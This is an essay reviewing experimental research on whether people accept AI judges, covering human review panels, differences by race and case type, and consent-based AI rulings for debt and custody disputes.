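In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether people would accept a machine as the judge. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story about John Smith, who wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

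Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. The average ratings below are calculated from their published estimates.

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing | Hard to understand | Easy to understand |
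|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

A hearing raised the algorithm's rating even though John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. But the algorithm still rated lower than a human who gave no hearing. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision would score about the same as a human who offered neither, and more than half a point below a human who offered both.

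The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. Only 12 percent came from a sense that it didn't understand John's perspective, and 2 percent from a sense that he lacked a voice. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. If they are roughly right, courts could narrow the gap by proving that their AI is accurate, though participants doubted the algorithm even after reading that it was accurate.

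In these experiments, an "understandable" decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could change one fact and see how the result would change. A large language model can write clear reasons for a debt ruling without showing the borrower how different facts would change the result, so the benefit that Chen and colleagues measured may not carry over to the rulings it drafts.

### Adding a human reviewer

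The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the closest test of how an approval panel affects the public. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some read about a court run by an algorithm alone, others about a human judge working alone, and a third group about a human judge who received the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. In the two versions with a human judge, the judge's review was either thorough or brief.

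Participants again thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding even a brief human review eliminated the difference. The researchers warn of "human-washing", meaning that token oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, reached a similar result with 264 participants, who rated a legal decision after learning whether it came from a human, an AI or both together. They thought the AI's decision was less fair than the human's, but viewed the joint and human decisions similarly. With only about 90 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between those two.

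A larger experiment did find one. For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, half for a bail case and half for a sentencing case. Each participant read about a judge who relied on expertise alone, combined expertise with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. Participants also picked words to describe what they had read, and the researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word.

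| Average score | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but those in the first two rows are small. That may be partly because the two scales included general statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and one short story is unlikely to change a person's opinion of judges in general. The word scores, which are more closely tied to the story, differ far more. On every measure, relying on AI alone lowered a judge's score, and combining AI with expertise made up more than half of that loss, but not all of it.

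These results are compatible with the 2026 experiments if human involvement removes most, and sometimes all, of the public's unease. It is less clear whether more thorough review reassures people further. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much humans were involved in decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They found that greater involvement can make such decisions seem fairer, but they studied government decisions, not court rulings.

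None of these experiments tests whether people trust a panel more than a single reviewer, and no other published study appears to. People might trust a panel more because a group seems harder to bribe or mislead, but they might trust it less if its members disagree in public. In 2009, James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott found that Americans accepted a Supreme Court decision more readily when they read that it was unanimous. If the same holds for panels that review AI, publishing each member's vote could make a court more accountable but reduce public confidence in it.

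Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give all participants the same debt ruling and vary whether one or three people reviewed it, whether the reviewers agreed, and whether they spent one minute or thirty. They should also tell some participants how many planted errors the reviewers had missed. If trust didn't fall among participants who were told that the reviewers had missed most of the errors, courts would know that public confidence doesn't reflect the quality of review.

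### Race and the type of case

Human review doesn't reassure everyone equally. In the 2026 experiments, it closed the gap completely for white participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. Chen and colleagues also found that Black participants rated courts combining a judge with an algorithm as less fair than white participants did.

The study by Fine and colleagues provides only weak evidence for the opposite pattern, although its abstract suggests that Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than white and Hispanic participants did. Black participants rated judges slightly higher overall, averaging 3.39 for fair procedure compared with 3.32 among white participants and 3.30 among Hispanic participants, but those averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.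 Its effect on fair procedure ratings differed only when the researchers also took account of whether the case was about bail or sentencing.

Distrust of courts could explain either pattern. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 percent of Black adults said that courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. Someone who holds that view has little reason to be reassured by a human reviewer and might hope that software would be less prejudiced than a judge. A court would have to ask the people who use it, because national averages don't show these differences.

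People also seem to care what the dispute is about. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (Fujita and Watamura, 2026) reports two studies, with 1,384 and 596 Japanese participants, on whether AI would be acceptable as the judge in a range of legal disputes. The first study covered 46 disputes. The answers fell into two groups. Participants strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships and were more open to AI for disputes about institutions and procedures. A custody case seems to belong in the first group, and a dispute with a card company over whether a payment arrived on time probably belongs in the second.

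In the 2020 robot-court experiment, the gap between the human and the algorithm did not clearly differ across the camera refund, bail and sentencing cases, but none of those cases involved a personal relationship between the two sides. The American experiments on human review didn't include a custody case either. It would be risky to assume that a brief review that reassured strangers reading about bail would also reassure a mother who has lost custody.

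### Bystanders and litigants

The participants had nothing to lose. They read a page about John Smith and answered some questions, while a real borrower has months to think about what happened to her and must live on a smaller wage. She may care much more about the result than they did, and she may want to know exactly who read her reply. The robot-court experiments also took place before ChatGPT appeared, so opinions may have changed since.

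Research on attitudes to AI in general has the same weakness. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and 12.4 percent on experiments within surveys. They conclude that trust in AI depends partly on which institution uses it and on that institution's history with the people concerned. People who trust their local court may therefore trust its AI before they know anything about the software.

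A court that introduced a panel could survey its own litigants. It would need to survey winners and losers separately, since people who win tend to think well of the procedure. It should ask again after six months, when a borrower has had wages deducted and a parent has lived with the order. It would also have to look for people who never answered the summons, because a survey handed out at hearings would miss everyone with a default judgment.

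### A panel that reassures people and corrects nothing

Trust is an attitude toward a person or institution, while trustworthiness is a quality of that person or institution. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't, so more trust is not always better.

Suppose two courts use the same AI, which gets 50 of every 1,000 debt rulings wrong. In the first court, three judges approve each draft in under a minute and overturn nothing. In the second, three judges read the files, correct 30 of the errors and report that they missed 20. If the public reacts as participants did in the 2026 experiments, people who hear only that judges review every ruling will trust both courts equally. The public might even trust the first court more because it reports no mistakes, although it leaves 30 more people per 1,000 cases with a wrong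 ruling.

The 50 errors show which panel is better in this example, but a real court wouldn't know about them unless it planted known errors or audited a sample. Without such evidence, neither the court nor the public can tell a careful panel from an idle one.

Public trust is therefore a poor substitute for the other premises, but perceived legitimacy still matters. If a custody panel makes good decisions but parents think a machine chose their child's home, more of them may ignore the order, and the child will suffer from the conflict. A court therefore has good reason to explain a panel that works well and to show the losing parent how the panel dealt with their evidence, but it should not promote a panel whose errors it has never measured.

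### Choosing a quick ruling by machine

The parties could also decide for themselves whether to trust the machine. Vos and Sales both see consent as one way for AI-driven decisions to begin. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may give up a protection in court if they understand what they are giving up and can refuse without a penalty.
2. A court could offer a quick AI ruling and keep a human judge available to anyone who prefers one.
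3. Someone who chooses the AI on those terms has agreed to the procedure, so they have a reason to accept the result even if they lose.

American federal courts already use consent in this way with human decision-makers. The two sides in a civil case can agree to let a magistrate judge conduct the trial and enter judgment, and the court must tell them that refusing will not harm their case. In *Roell v. Withrow* (2003), the Supreme Court accepted that a party can consent through conduct alone, by taking part after learning of the right to refuse. That rule could be dangerous if applied to AI, because a borrower who clicked through an online form might appear to have agreed to let an AI decide the case without having read about it.

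Letting the losing side request a human hearing after reading the AI ruling gives it strong protection, but saves the court less time than making both sides give up that right beforehand. Suppose borrowers and companies choose an AI ruling in 1,000 cases, and a human hearing takes half an hour. If the losing side requests a fresh hearing in 300 of them, the court spends 150 hours on hearings instead of 500. If both sides must give up the human judge beforehand, the court saves all 500 hours, but the borrower has to decide whether to trust a system she has never seen at work.

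The borrower is also at a disadvantage against the card company. A company with thousands of claims soon learns how the AI tends to rule and will choose it for the types of dispute where the company does well, while the borrower may be in court for the only time in her life. A court could reduce the company's advantage by publishing how often borrowers win before the AI and before human judges for each common type of dispute.

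Consent works less well in family cases. Two parents can agree to let software calculate how to divide their savings, but they can't give up protections that belong to their child. Courts generally check parents' custody agreements against the child's interests, and would have the same reason to check an AI ruling that both parents had agreed in advance to accept. One parent may also agree because of threats from the other that the court doesn't know about.

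### A cheaper court for poorer people

The main objection to the consent argument is that poorer litigants would have no real choice. A borrower might have to choose between an AI ruling tomorrow and a human hearing in nine months. The hearing could cost her a day's pay, a bus fare and childcare, while the company suing her sends a lawyer who handles twenty cases that morning. She may pick the AI because she can't afford to wait, even though she would prefer a judge. Richer people would keep human judges, and courts would have created a lesser form of justice for everyone else.

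The Nation (2026) similarly criticizes the claim that AI can close America's "justice gap". It argues that nearly a century of efforts to make the system apply equally has achieved little, and that the new remedy is a tool "widely promoted by rich white people". Poorer litigants have good reason to ask why richer ones aren't the first to use the tool, although its promoters' background doesn't determine whether it works.

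The objection holds even if the AI makes no more mistakes than a judge. New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm’s edge* (2026), which summarises an article by the lawyer Ben Roe, observes that "the symbolic authority of a human judge remains potent". If mainly people with money get a human judge, a borrower whose case goes to AI may take that as a sign that her case matters little, even if the AI rules correctly. In Tyler's terms, this is a complaint about respect. Separate tiers could also become more unequal over time. Once most small claims go to AI, a government short of money could cut the number of judges who hear the rest, which would lengthen the wait and push more people towards AI.

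Supporters can reply that the lesser form of justice already exists. In Los Angeles debt cases, few defendants respond, and court staff check each request for default judgment in minutes. A borrower in that position has no attentive judge to lose. If an AI system asked her simple questions on her phone in the evening, included her answers in the file and explained the result, she might get more attention than she does now. The 2021 bail experiment gives this reply some support, because participants thought that an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision was about as fair as a human who offered neither.

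Online procedures could also be fairer to some groups. Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy (2020), in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, point out that judges have unconscious biases that are hard to correct, especially under heavy caseloads. They hope online proceedings can help, because a litigant's race, sex or age may be less visible. But human judges can also decide cases online, so this is a better argument for online procedures than for AI rulings.

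The supporters' reply is strongest for people who now get almost no attention, and weaker for parents in a custody dispute, who usually do get a hearing. Supporters also assume that the only alternative to AI is leaving the court as it is. A checklist and a few more minutes per file might help borrowers as much as AI would, and a clearer summons might bring more of them to court. Borrowers who don't open the summons won't choose the AI either, so offering it does nothing for many of the people the present system treats worst.

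A court that offered a choice between an AI ruling and a human judge could protect that choice by charging nothing extra for the judge, setting a maximum wait of perhaps 60 days, and letting people attend by phone outside working hours. To test how freely people choose, it could make the AI ruling the default for a random half of borrowers and a human hearing the default for the rest, and let either group switch easily. If nearly everyone kept their default, their agreement to an AI ruling would be weak evidence that they wanted a machine to decide.
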